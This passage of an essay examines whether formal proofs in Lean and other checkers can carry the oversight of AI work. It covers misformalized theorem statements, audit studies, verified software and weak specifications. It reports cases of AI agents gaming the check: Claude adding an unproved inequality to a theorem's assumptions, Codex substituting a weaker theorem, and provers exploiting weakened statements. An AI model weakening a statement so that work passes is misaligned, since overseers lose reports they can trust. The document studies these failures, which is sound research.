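| Division by zero | In Lean, 1 / 0 = 0 | "Some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0" is provable |
| Half of an equivalence | "If n is divisible by 4, then n is even" for a claimed "if and only if" | The formal theorem is weaker, and hides that the full claim is false |
| Placeholder definition | "Smooth" defined as `True` | Every object counts as smooth |

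The arithmetic conventions exist because a function in Lean has to return a value for every input. They do no harm if the author assumes that the divisor isn't zero. Contradictory assumptions are usually harder to spot than those in the table. In one collection, a problem about the smallest period of a sequence required that no smaller number be a period. Lean could easily prove that some smaller number was a period (probably zero, since shifting a sequence by zero places changes nothing). No sequence satisfied the assumptions, so a prover could prove the conclusion from the contradiction alone.

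Placeholder definitions are a particular danger when an AI system writes the definitions. The list of axioms reveals a definition that the author left unfinished with `sorry`. But Lean accepts a definition that consists only of `True` as complete, so the list doesn't reveal it.

A mistake can make a formal statement too weak or make it false. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two AI provers 20 problems with mechanically certified faults, and neither solved any. On the corrected versions, one prover solved three and the other solved two. A false statement can't be proved, so it is usually less dangerous than a weak one to someone deciding what to believe. Open conjectures are an exception, since a disproof of a badly written version can be mistaken for a disproof of the conjecture itself.

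The fault may also lie in the source. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a large Google DeepMind-led collection of research problems in Lean, sorts misformalizations by whether the original text was clear but mistranslated, left out details, or was itself mistaken. Problem 978 on a well-known list of Paul Erdős's questions left out details. The question was whether a polynomial f of degree k takes infinitely many values that aren't divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. If some prime's (k − 2)th power divides every value of f, the answer is trivially no, and Erdős obviously didn't mean to ask about such polynomials. After several attempts at formalization, the informal problem gained a condition that rules this out, along with two conditions on k.

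### What a person has to read

Pollack answered that a person must read the statement, any assumptions the proof leaves outstanding, and every definition the statement relies on, directly or through other definitions. Like Appel and colleagues, he saw no need to read lemmas or definitions that appear only inside the proof.

For Fermat's Last Theorem, the list ends with elementary arithmetic. The proof also needs elliptic curves and modular forms, but if the definition of a modular form were wrong, either some later step would fail or the argument would still prove the theorem. Mathlib already had a statement of the theorem to match against, so everyone who had looked at that statement before would also have had to miss any mistake in it. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests language models on conjectures about integer sequences, similarly says that its problems have a relatively low risk of misformalization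 because they generally involve only integers and elementary operations.

The Liquid Tensor Experiment was a much harder case. Peter Scholze asked for a formal proof of a theorem that he considered important and wasn't entirely sure of. The final statement takes only a few lines, but it concerns objects from condensed mathematics, a theory that Scholze and Dustin Clausen had developed a few years earlier. Those lines depend on many layers of definitions that the volunteers wrote for the project.

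The volunteers began by formalizing the statement. Commelin (2021) reported in a January discussion thread, *liquid tensor experiment*, that he, Adam Topaz and Kevin Buzzard had been formalizing the project's goal, and that the proof was still to be done. According to the Lean prover community's project page, the first half was announced in May 2021 and the second was completed in July 2022.

To show that the definitions meant what they should, the team added a folder of examples, with files for the main objects in the statement. The files prove facts a mathematician would expect to hold if the definitions were right. According to a blog post by the Lean prover community, the team tried to make the files readable for mathematicians with little experience of Lean, who could look through the examples, then read the final statement, and be "reasonably confident" that the project had succeeded.

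A reader who distrusts a definition of "prime" could look for proofs that 2, 3 and 5 are prime and that 1 and 4 aren't. A bad definition might still pass, since these examples don't determine how it treats other numbers. A general theorem, such as that every number greater than 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, is a better test. Sometimes one theorem is enough. All complete ordered fields have the same structure, so a proof that the real numbers as defined form one shows that the definition is right. But a person still has to read the definition of a complete ordered field, so the method replaces a long definition with a shorter or more familiar one.

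*Formal Conjectures* asks contributors to do this routinely. Its 2,144 test statements and 608 statements that develop the basic theory of new definitions together make up 36% of the collection.

### How often the statements are wrong

The best measurements come from the problem collections that researchers use to test AI provers. miniF2F has 488 problems, mostly from mathematics competitions, each stated in both ordinary language and a formal language. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, checked all of them by hand. They found discrepancies between the two versions for more than half of the problems and corrected over 300 Lean statements. Sixteen of the formal statements were impossible to prove as written.

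The figure of "more than half" overstates how often the formalizers misunderstood the mathematics. Many of the discrepancies are simplifications, such as a Lean statement that supplies the answer a contestant would have had to find. Such a theorem is useful for checking whether an equation's solution is 7, but not for measuring how well an AI system does in competitions.

*Formal Conjectures* reports an audit of 100 statements from its own collection, which combined earlier fixes with manual and AI-assisted checks. It found 14 that weren't faithful:

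- Seven had small changes in meaning and were still valid problems, at least as hard as the originals.
- Four were unprovable.
- Three were weaker than intended.

Only the last three could have let someone get credit for proving an easier theorem. The paper treats 14% as a lower bound. The error rate for research mathematics alone may be higher, because only 50 of the 100 statements were research results. The others included 34 tests and a few textbook problems, which should be easier to get right.

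*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative study. Its team, which included experienced Lean users with expertise in a range of fields, wrote Lean versions of the main theorems of 50 recent Annals papers by hand. They reviewed each statement in depth for bad edge cases and missing assumptions, and sometimes wrote to the papers' authors. They then had AI models audit each file three times, and the audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formal statements.

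For seven other papers, the audits found that the published theorem was false as written because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. One theorem bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of log ℓ but doesn't exclude ℓ = 1, for which the bound is zero. No referee or reader would worry about that omission, but a proof assistant won't accept a proof of the theorem until that case is excluded. Browning and colleagues know of no further mistakes since they released the corrected statements in August 2026.

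Before the audits, careful experts were wrong about 22% of the time, even though they had chosen the theorems partly because they were the easiest to state. The audits then caught mistakes that people had missed, which is encouraging for AI judges, though other studies of them are less encouraging.

Ospanov and colleagues tested Herald, an AI system that translates problems into Lean, on half of miniF2F. The automated judge was a language model that translated the Lean statement back into English and compared it with the original. People then reviewed the same output:

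| Attempts per problem | Accepted by the automated judge | Accepted by people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Up to 128 | 97.5% | 62.7% |

The automated judge was slightly stricter than the people when the translator had one attempt, but allowing up to 128 attempts raised the judge's acceptance rate by 48 percentage points and the people's by 7. These figures come from two separate experiments, which may have set up the judge slightly differently. Still, the pattern resembles what Reddy M and Karmakar found with their statistical judge. If a translator can keep trying until the judge approves, much of what the judge approves will be wrong.

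A checker can also fail in the opposite way, by raising false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave language models 92 problems with known labels and asked them to check each one for six kinds of error. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were right. The warnings can help a person decide what to look at first, but that person still has to dismiss about three false warnings for each real one.

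What counts as an error may itself be unclear. *Fyan* (2026) tested its own AI audit on 300 pairs of informal and formal statements that already had labels. The labels first had to be redone against a single criterion, which changed 56 statements from consistent to inconsistent and none the other way. Even with the new labels, the audit missed 46 inconsistencies. In all 46, it had detected a difference but classified it as a permitted conversion. Two competent people might also disagree about whether a theorem about nonnegative real numbers is a fair rendering of one about positive ones.

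### Statements that a person fixed in advance

A formal statement is more likely to say what was meant if a person writes it before anyone has a proof. The prover then can't adjust the statement to something provable, and other people have time to look for mistakes.

This worked well for several results in 2026. In July, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when a map given by polynomials has an inverse of the same kind. According to Porto (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, people formalized it independently in Lean and Isabelle within hours, against a statement of the conjecture that already existed. That statement came from the Formal Conjectures collection. The collection also supplied the statement for a later result of Alpöge's about the six-dimensional sphere, and for OpenAI's proof that certain solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations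 for fluid flow break down. OpenAI changed only technical details such as the imports and the notation. (Rute's file shows that even a change of notation needs checking.)

The results are worse when the prover also writes the statement. Tekriwal, Teranishi and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing*, gave AI coding agents written proofs about numerical algorithms and asked for Lean versions. Without explicit rules, Claude tried only to get the files to compile, and it sometimes added an inequality to the theorem's assumptions instead of proving it. Codex couldn't prove Taylor's theorem for several variables, so at first it substituted the one-variable version. After the researchers reminded it of the rule in its instructions that "a faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem", Codex restored the original statement and left a gap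 in the proof, which another AI prover, Aristotle, filled in about 12 minutes.

In a third case, Claude took a theorem about real matrices and stated it for complex matrices instead, because Mathlib defines a concept it needed over the complex numbers. The complex version may well cover real matrices, but somebody has to notice the change and check that it does. These are a few case studies and don't give an error rate. Tekriwal and colleagues concluded that agents are effective at proofs once a person has settled the definitions and statements, and that people still have to audit the statements.

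Larger tests give similar results. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites ShadowBench, a benchmark of research-level statements on which 61.8% of the best agent's translations compiled but only 11.2% had the right meaning. A reward based only on whether Lean accepts the output would count the 50.6% that compiled with the wrong meaning as successes. Jana and colleagues trained a model with a reward that also covered matching the meaning. On their own benchmark, adding their system to Claude Code raised the share of problems translated with the right meaning from 41.9% to 79.8% when the agent had up to four attempts. About one problem in five still had no faithful translation.

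A statement fixed in advance can still be wrong. Browning and colleagues counted 3,604 formal statements in the Formal Conjectures collection as of October 2026, and 511 corrections to misformalizations by then. (The collection's own paper gives 291 fixes, so the counting methods evidently differ.) The collection's maintainers regularly run AI provers on the open problems, and when a prover finds a proof or disproof, it is usually because the formal statement was wrong. This is a useful way to find mistakes, but it catches only those that make a statement easy enough for a prover to settle.

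In late 2025, Boris Alexeev used Aristotle to prove a version of Erdős's Problem 124. Lean accepted the proof and nobody disputes it, but accounts differ on which theorem it proved. *Formal Conjectures* says that the formal statement mistakenly included an extra assumption, but that the proof didn't use it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that Aristotle exploited a formulation weaker than the one Erdős intended. Both accounts may be right, since there could have been more than one discrepancy.

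### Is the statement all that needs judging?

In a short blog post, *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, Miranda (2026) concludes that if someone can formalize a proof, Lean checks it "deterministically and for free", and people only have to judge whether the formal theorem is the one they meant. He was responding to QEDBench, a benchmark that took more than 1,000 hours of PhD-level grading to measure how well language models assess proofs in ordinary language. He thinks that effort was misdirected. In his view, a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof, and no kernel can detect the mismatch.

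He is right that for most formal theorems, the remaining uncertainty is whether the statement says what was meant. With a current kernel and a second checker, a false proof is very unlikely to pass unless someone built it on purpose, while careful experts got 11 of 50 statements wrong. But he understates the computation that checking requires, since a build can take up to 563 core-hours. Lean's kernel and nanoda also shared the faulty test for propositions, which contradicts his claim that judges who agree can all be wrong together but the kernel can't.

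A more important objection is that people often want to know whether the particular proof they were given is correct. A formal proof of the same theorem doesn't show a teacher whether a student's argument works, or a journal whether an author's does. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, describe how a check in Lean can miss this kind of error. Suppose a written proof derives b from a and then c from b, but b doesn't follow from a. A strong prover may go directly from a to c, which would hide the error.

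Their system therefore breaks the written proof into small steps, translates the suspicious ones into Lean and scores how well each translation preserves the original claim:

S = √(P × C) × H

The formula is S = √(P × C) × H, where P is the share of the premises that the translation keeps, C is the same for the conclusion, and H is an overall score that falls if, for example, an implication points the wrong way. If a translation keeps one of two premises and the whole conclusion, and H is 0.9, then S = √(0.5 × 1) × 0.9 ≈ 0.64. A language model supplies all three numbers, so the result still depends on its judgment. On 350 olympiad problems, the system identified the first wrong step, or correctly found none, 81% of the time, compared with 72% for a language model that judged the proofs directly. Lean can help check proofs written in ordinary language, though they evidently still need a judge.

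Miranda could reply that all this will matter less once mathematicians write formal proofs from the start. That may be so for finding out which theorems are true. He also calls writing the proof the tractable part of the job and the statement the bottleneck. The *Annals* project gives that view some support. Browning and colleagues spent ten months writing 50 statements, and within seven weeks of their release, outside teams had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of them.

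### Cost, capability and reliability for the statement alone

In the *Annals* project, preparing statements that people could trust took longer than formally proving most of them. This comparison is between calendar times, not amounts of work, and the provers could start from published proofs. The ten months spent preparing the statements also included adding definitions to Mathlib. But a judge who can't accept the producer's statement has to get one from somewhere else, so for theorems like these it is no longer obvious that judging takes less effort than doing.

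Each theorem should take less work to review over time, because many theorems share definitions. Once people have reviewed Mathlib's definition of a group, nobody has to review it again for each theorem about groups. Pollack hoped that mathematicians would one day state all new conjectures in terms of accepted formal definitions, and then the question of what a formula means would hardly arise. That is still far off for much of mathematics. Browning and colleagues rated 207 papers by how hard it would be to state their main theorems in Lean, and 30 got the highest difficulty rating, meaning that someone would first have to complete a major research project on the definitions.

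The capability reading does better, because a person can understand a statement without knowing how to prove it. Several of the *Annals* theorems are about finite groups and have elementary statements that a good student could check, but their proofs depend on the classification of the finite simple groups, which runs to more than ten thousand pages. Judges only have to understand the statement, but that still excludes most people from judging the Liquid Tensor Experiment's statement directly, just as it excludes Wentworth from judging the theorem about his fridge.

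Reliability is the weakest of the three. Errors in the kernel are rare and can be fixed once for every theorem, but errors in statements are common, and each new statement can have new ones. A hostile or merely persistent producer would also tend to find these errors, since a statement that is slightly too weak is easier to prove. The best protections are having a person settle the statement in advance, keeping it short, testing its definitions, and having several people and models look for mistakes. With all of these, a one-line statement about whole numbers is about as reliable as anything in mathematics, but a statement that an agent has just written, with forty new definitions, may be no more reliable than an ordinary referee's report.

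### Comparing two formal versions

The kernel can also help catch a wrong formalization. If two people formalize the same theorem independently, someone can try to prove the two versions equivalent and have the kernel check the proof. It may be possible to prove a particular pair equivalent even though the problem is undecidable in general, which is the reason Jana and colleagues give for needing a judge to compare meanings.

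Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a topology exercise whose early version defined a "perfect set" as a closed set equal to its set of cluster points. A later version used Mathlib's definition, which had since been added. A mathematician would switch between the two without comment, but in Lean someone has to prove that they are equivalent. Such a proof is good evidence that both are right, because two people are unlikely to make different mistakes that lead to equivalent definitions.

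An equivalence between definitions tells us more than an equivalence between proved theorems. Any two true statements are logically equivalent, so once both theorems have proofs, their equivalence follows immediately. Lean could prove in this way that Fermat's Last Theorem is equivalent to 1 + 1 = 2. A proof that two theorems are equivalent is informative only if it doesn't use a proof of either one.

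The wrong version of Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is provable, so proving or refuting its equivalence to the right version would amount to proving or refuting the conjecture itself. Nobody can do either at present, so a person who compared the two versions would get stuck. Getting stuck on what should be a routine proof is a good reason to look at the statements again, although it doesn't reveal which of them is wrong.

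An equivalence proof also can't detect a mistake that both versions share. Two people working from the same paper may both leave out an assumption that the paper leaves out, and two copies of the same language model may misread a sentence in the same way. Browning and colleagues found that authors in some fields rely on conventions they never state. A paper may not specify which kind of solution to a differential equation it means, or whether the Fourier transform is a function or a more general object called a distribution. Outsiders who all guess the most common meaning will produce equivalent statements, and all of them may be wrong. When Browning and colleagues couldn't tell what a theorem meant, they asked the people who wrote it.

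## Specifications for software, where the gap lies between the proof and the world

Most of the theorems so far have been about mathematical objects, so a reader who understands the statement has nothing else to compare it with. For software, the judge has to check that the specification, the formal statement of what a program must do, expresses what the program's users want, which raises the problem of misformalization again. The judge also has to check that the mathematical model of the program matches the physical machine that runs it, because the kernel checks only a proof about the model, while the users depend on the machine.

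### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose we want a program that sorts a list of numbers. The obvious requirement is that the output is in order, and this program meets it:

```
def emptySort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem emptySort_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
    (emptySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

`Pairwise (· ≤ ·)` means that no element is larger than any element after it. The program ignores its input and returns the empty list, which meets this condition because it has no elements.

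The specification should also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Requiring only the same length isn't enough, as a few possible outputs for the input [2, 1, 2] show:

| Output | In order | In order, same length | In order, same numbers equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| [] | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| [1, 2] | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
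| [0, 0, 0] | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| [2, 1, 2] | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| [1, 2, 2] (correct) | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

*Intent Formalization* (2026) proposes measuring specifications by whether they accept correct behavior and how much incorrect behavior they reject. The first specification rejects one of these four wrong outputs, the second rejects three, and the third rejects all four. The paper also mentions a specification in Dafny, a language for verified programs. Expert reviewers had rated the specification as strong, but an automated measure showed that it accepted incorrect behavior.

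The last specification in the table allows exactly one output for each list of numbers, but it doesn't limit the program's running time or memory. A program that tries every ordering of the list until it finds one that is in order also satisfies it. A list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10^18 orderings, so at a billion per second, the program could take 77 years. One can add a limit on the number of steps, but then the specification has to define a step, and the time in seconds still depends on the processor. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, give a similar specification for a program that sorts every third element of a list, and deliberately leave out memory layout and runtime errors.

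Even specialists can get the specification for sorting wrong. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of programming tasks with specifications in Lean. A poster by Thakur and colleagues about the project uses sorting to explain formal specifications. But the condition printed there refers only to the input list, not the output, so it amounts to saying that every list is already in order. Anyone who tried to prove it would have noticed the mistake, since the condition is false for [2, 1]. Even if the condition referred to the output, it still wouldn't require the output to contain the input's numbers. A proof attempt wouldn't reveal that mistake, because `emptySort` would satisfy the condition.

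### The objections of 1979 and 1988

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that verification would never do for software what proof does for mathematics. (Two of them returned to the subject in the 2026 essay about trust in proof checkers.) In their view, mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which they explain it to colleagues who restate it in their own terms, generalize it and use it elsewhere. This works best for theorems with short, attractive statements, such as "every … is a …", and badly for statements with many conditions and exceptions. A payroll system's specification is much more like the second kind. De Millo and his coauthors expected that nobody would discuss the verification of such a program, so people would have to take it on faith. They also objected that specifications of real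 programs are complex and that change is inevitable.

*Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979) collects letters from readers. Richard Hill, who had ten years' experience with statistical software, wrote that he couldn't recall any case in which a proof of correctness would have been useful. He thought testing could find the serious programming errors, while errors in the specification escaped both tests and proofs and were often extremely expensive to fix. He cited a survey of 69 data-processing organizations, which on average spent 48% of their staff hours on maintaining and enhancing programs. Of that time, 40% went to enhancements for users and only 17% to emergency fixes and routine debugging. Joshua Turner argued that a specification in machine-readable form is itself a program, about as long as the original and as likely to contain errors, so a verifier could show only that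 the two versions agree.

Leslie Lamport defended proof in the same issue. He noted that the journal's policy for publishing programs had rules about indentation and comments but didn't ask authors to show that their programs were correct. He compared testing a program to checking a geometry theorem by drawing diagrams, and denied that a "general election" could decide whether a theorem is correct. In a later comment on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport wrote that De Millo and his coauthors had made excellent observations, but he thought they had contrasted a reasonable engineering approach with a view of verification that only its most naive advocates held.

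Proof assistants resolve the part of the 1979 argument about unread proofs. If a kernel has checked the proof, people can discuss the specification and ignore the rest, as they can with the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But somebody still has to discuss the specification, and fewer people will volunteer to do that for a payroll system than for a famous theorem.

Turner is right about some programs. Thakur and colleagues left out a task about the MD5 checksum, a short fingerprint of a file computed by a fixed procedure, partly because its specification would have to describe the exact computation. Sorting is different, because the same two conditions specify every sorting algorithm, however long its code. Even when a specification is as long as the program, a proof that the two agree has some value if different people wrote them, because it rules out every mistake that only one person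 made.

The strength of the objection about change depends on what changes. If programmers make the code faster without changing what it should do, the specification stays the same and only the proof needs work. Slides from Lean's developers describe such a case at Microsoft, where engineers are rewriting a cryptographic library and verifying it in Lean. The code keeps changing to suit particular processors, and the team adapts the proofs. One team member claims that they verify code faster than they can write it. But if users want the program to do something new, as with the enhancements in Hill's survey, somebody has to judge a new specification.

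James Fetzer objected in 1988 that a proof can't show how a physical computer will behave, because proofs are about formal descriptions and nobody can completely describe a computer's chips and electrical charges. Klein, in *Operating System Verification*, calls Fetzer's article "ultimately pointless", because the same reasoning would rule out any science that uses mathematics to predict reality. This is a good reply to the claim that verification is impossible, but there is still a gap between the proof and the machine. Klein himself lists four places where mistakes can occur: in formalizing the requirements, the design or the physical system, and in the proof itself. A proof checker's kernel helps only with mistakes in the proof.

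De Millo and his coauthors remarked that people trust the equations for stress in materials because they see bridges stand. By the same standard, we should look at how verified software has held up.

### Verified systems under test

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. When its developers finished the first full proof in 2009, it had about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof took about 200,000 lines in Isabelle. Thakur and colleagues cite a figure of more than 20 person-years for the development.

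That first proof showed that the C code does what the kernel's abstract specification describes. The developers of seL4 later extended it to the machine code for two processor families, so users of those versions no longer have to trust the compiler. They also proved that the specification guarantees integrity (no program can change data without permission) and confidentiality (no program can read data without permission). These proofs also check the specification itself, because the integrity proof would have failed if the specification had accidentally allowed one program to overwrite another's data. A reader who finds the full specification too long can therefore get some assurance from a much shorter security property. Still, the developers warn that proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

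seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proofs take for granted, including that:

- about 340 lines of assembly code, which mainly handle entry to and exit from the kernel, are correct;
- about 1,200 lines of boot code leave the kernel in a proper starting state;
- the assembly code manages the processor's caches correctly;
- devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are either absent or well behaved;
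- the hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.

The confidentiality proof also leaves out timing, so a program might still infer a secret from how long an operation takes. In the part of the argument about the kernel's own use of memory, the developers say readers have to trust them to have found all the necessary conditions.

This list supports Fetzer's point in detail, but the proof still greatly narrows what a reviewer has to check. Instead of suspecting every line, as in an ordinary kernel, a reviewer of seL4 can concentrate on some 1,500 lines of code and a few facts about the hardware. The developers consider these assumptions much more likely to cause trouble than an error in the proof checker.

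CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that it preserves the meaning of the programs it translates, has had a more independent test. John Regehr's group at the University of Utah wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, then compiled these programs with several compilers and compared the results. In 2011, the group reported bugs in every compiler it had tested. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* recounts that the group found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimizations but found some in its front end, which the proof didn't cover at the time. Another problem came from CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor, which put no limit on a number that the real instruction stores in 16 bits. The assembler rejected the faulty code. By early 2011, the group had used about six years of processor time testing CompCert and could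 no longer find a program that the newest version translated wrongly.

Distributed systems, in which several computers work together over a network, depend more on their surroundings. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three such systems that had machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or give users wrong results. Most were at the boundary between verified code and the unverified code that handled files and network messages. A few were in the specifications or the verification tools, and none were in the verified protocols themselves. These were research prototypes, so the number of bugs is weak evidence about verified systems today, but their location is consistent with what the Utah group had found in CompCert.

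#### The faults in lean-zip

In 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib in Lean, and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems says that for any data smaller than one gigabyte,

decompress(compress(data)) = data

This specification has already changed once, since a later version shown by Lean's developers lets the caller choose the size limit. A pair of functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy the equation, so the theorem alone doesn't show that lean-zip makes files smaller or that other software can read them. Users have to rely for that on its other theorems and on the tests for zlib, which lean-zip passed.

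A writer at kirancodes.me asked an AI agent to attack the verified code, after removing the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn it was verified. The agent used fuzzing, which runs a program on many altered inputs to see whether it fails. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the code almost 106 million times and found two faults.

One was in the part that reads ZIP archives, which had no theorems. An archive records the size of the files inside it, and lean-zip tried to allocate that much memory without checking whether the archive was big enough to contain them. A 156-byte archive with a recorded size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program crash. Nobody had written a specification that would have ruled this out.

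The other fault was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, because it needs some space for its own records. A 64-bit processor discards multiples of 2^64, so for n = 2^64 − 1, the sum is

(2^64 − 1) + 24 = 2^64 + 23, which the processor stores as 23

The runtime then reserved 23 bytes but let the program read far more into them, which could overwrite other data in memory. This fault affected every version of Lean up to then. It lay outside the program, like the overflowing memory counter that OpenAI reported in September, so no theorem about lean-zip would have revealed it.

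The agent found no memory errors in the verified code itself, which is impressive for a compression library. But the equation about compressing and decompressing doesn't cover memory use, and Lean's type system prevents many memory errors whether or not anyone proves a theorem. So the result is better evidence for the value of writing such software in Lean than for the value of proving that theorem. The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip compressed, while an attacker would send a file made some other way.

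### When AI systems write the specification

The agents that wrote lean-zip show that AI systems can produce programs and proofs. It is harder to find out whether they can write good specifications, because somebody has to judge the results.

CLEVER has 161 small programming tasks, each in two parts. In the first part, an AI model reads a description in English, writes a specification, and proves it equivalent to a hidden one written by a person. In the second, it writes a program and proves that it satisfies the human specification. In 2025, the most tasks any system completed was 3 for the first part and 14 for the second, and no system completed both parts for more than one task. The first part also requires a proof, usually a longer one, so its lower score doesn't show that specifications are harder than proofs. A model could write a perfect specification and fail to prove it equivalent.

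In CLEVER, Thakur and colleagues wanted to avoid the weak specifications in an earlier collection, FVAPPS. One FVAPPS task asks for the least money needed to win every vote in an election where some voters want payment and others follow the crowd. The formal version requires only that the answer be at least zero, be no more than a certain total, and equal zero in a few easy cases, so a program that always returns 0 satisfies it. To do better, people spent an average of 25 minutes writing each CLEVER specification and another 15 minutes reviewing it.

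Even so, about half of the specifications turned out to be faulty. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, used three AI agents to audit the collection and found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 human specifications. CLEVER's creators reviewed every finding and accepted all of them. In 21 specifications, the authors had misinterpreted the English description. In 15, they had written "P and Q" where they meant "if P, then Q". For example, suppose a program should return the largest element of any nonempty list. If the specification says "the list is nonempty and the output is its largest element", no program can satisfy it, because it has to hold for the empty list too. (The provable version of Goldbach's conjecture had the opposite mistake.)

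Sosso and colleagues also found that trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the faulty specifications. For many of the others, the agents wrote a program and proved that it met the faulty specification (34 times for Claude). This happened more often when the mistake made the specification too weak. Weakening a specification makes the proof easier, as weakening a theorem does.

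The agents did much better at writing specifications, producing arguably valid ones for up to 98.8% of the tasks, although the agents themselves judged validity, with some inspection by Sosso and colleagues. The most successful agent could prove its specifications equivalent to the human ones for only 67 tasks, or 42%. Most of the gap between these figures came from faults in the human specifications. In 13 tasks, the English description allowed more than one reasonable reading, so a specification could differ from the human one without being wrong.

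Results on other tests are much weaker. In Stanford's *VeriBench*, agents must translate a Python program into Lean and add tests, specifications and theorems. Files from the Codex agent, running GPT-5.4, always compiled, but their theorems covered only about 10% of what the human reference called for, and no agent exceeded 16%. The same agent and model wrote arguably valid specifications for up to 93% of CLEVER's tasks. The two percentages don't measure the same ability, because VeriBench requires a whole set of theorems and uses a language model to estimate their coverage.

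*TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari et al., 2026) tests specifications written in TLA+, a language that Lamport designed for describing systems. A program goes through every state the system can reach, so the test relies on neither a prover nor a model's opinion. All models wrote valid TLA+ far more often than correct TLA+. The strongest model's specifications were correct 16% of the time, or 26% when it was told which names to use, so names account for only some of the failures.

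Yang and colleagues instead insert known inputs and outputs into each specification. A model should be able to prove that a good specification accepts the correct outputs, but not that it accepts outputs from deliberately damaged programs. The best model's specifications passed for 28% of the tasks. But even with human-written specifications, the best available prover could prove all the correct cases for only 30% of the tasks. The low scores therefore reflect the limits of the prover at least as much as the quality of the specifications.

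Finding a proof can also be the bottleneck when the specification already exists. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 specifications from two collections and asked for programs with proofs. The models proved their programs correct for 15% and 19% of the tasks in one collection and for under 1% in the other. More than half of the programs for the first collection passed all their tests but had no proof or disproof of correctness after 50 attempts at each. In the audit by Sosso and colleagues, the same Claude model, working as an agent with Lean's search tools, proved programs correct for 90% of CLEVER's sound specifications. The tasks differ, but the tools probably account for a good part of the improvement. Better tools and models make proofs easier to get, but they don't make it clearer whether the specification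 is right.

*Vero* (2026), a benchmark of larger programs, includes a formal audit that can show whether a specification is possible to satisfy. The paper acknowledges that passing it doesn't make a specification correct or complete, so people review every one. In CLEVER, AI agents found dozens of mistakes that human reviewers had missed, which suggests that AI systems should review Vero's specifications too.

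### How much of the advantage is left

Of the three readings, reliability holds up best for the code that a proof covers. The Utah group looked hard for errors in CompCert's verified optimizations and found none, and lean-zip's verified code survived a serious attack. Outside the verified code, the judge has little more protection than with ordinary software. Every verified line benefits a user who only wants to compress files, but an attacker can target the archive reader or the runtime instead. A list of assumptions like seL4's reduces this problem if the list is complete, because the judge can then check the same places an attacker would.

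When a specification describes what users want, people can judge work well beyond their own ability. Someone who knows nothing about compression algorithms can understand that decompressing a file should give back the original, and can judge a proof of this that they could never have written. But judging whether seL4's assumptions about caches and memory hold on a particular chip takes a hardware specialist. The judgment therefore has to be divided among people with different skills, and someone also has to notice when a requirement, such as a limit on memory, is missing.

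The saving in effort is the least secure advantage. Running the kernel still takes little compute, but Yang and colleagues note that writing a precise specification often takes more effort than verifying the program against it. Their own specifications for 164 short programs took several person-weeks. If specifying a ten-line function takes forty minutes, that may well be longer than reading the function would take. The saving is much larger when a short specification covers a long program, or when many programs share one. A formal definition of the C language is long, but people can use it for every C program they verify. A payroll system has no such advantage, because pay rules make up most of the program and somebody has to check them again whenever they change.

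## Whether requiring proofs can carry the oversight of AI systems

A user of verified software still has to judge its specification and assumptions. Some people want to oversee AI systems the same way, by requiring proofs and judging only what has been proved and under which assumptions. This would be most useful once AI systems produce more work than anyone can read, as happened in mathematics in the autumn of 2026.

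### More mathematics than people can read

On September 8, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether their solutions always stay smooth. The model's proof constructs a solution that breaks down after a finite time. Mint reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalize and verify it.

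Formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture took more than twice as much work as finding it, whereas for Navier–Stokes, formalization took about a fifth as long as the search. The Navier–Stokes figure compares elapsed time, which is a poor guide to how much computing the model used. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had also been working on the problem. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), they alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas and then spent some $15 million on computing. OpenAI denied the allegations.

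On October 6, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, which its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes as "a broad range of new mathematical results". The manuscripts form 372 families. A family can include a main result, supporting arguments, consequences and alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and an average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

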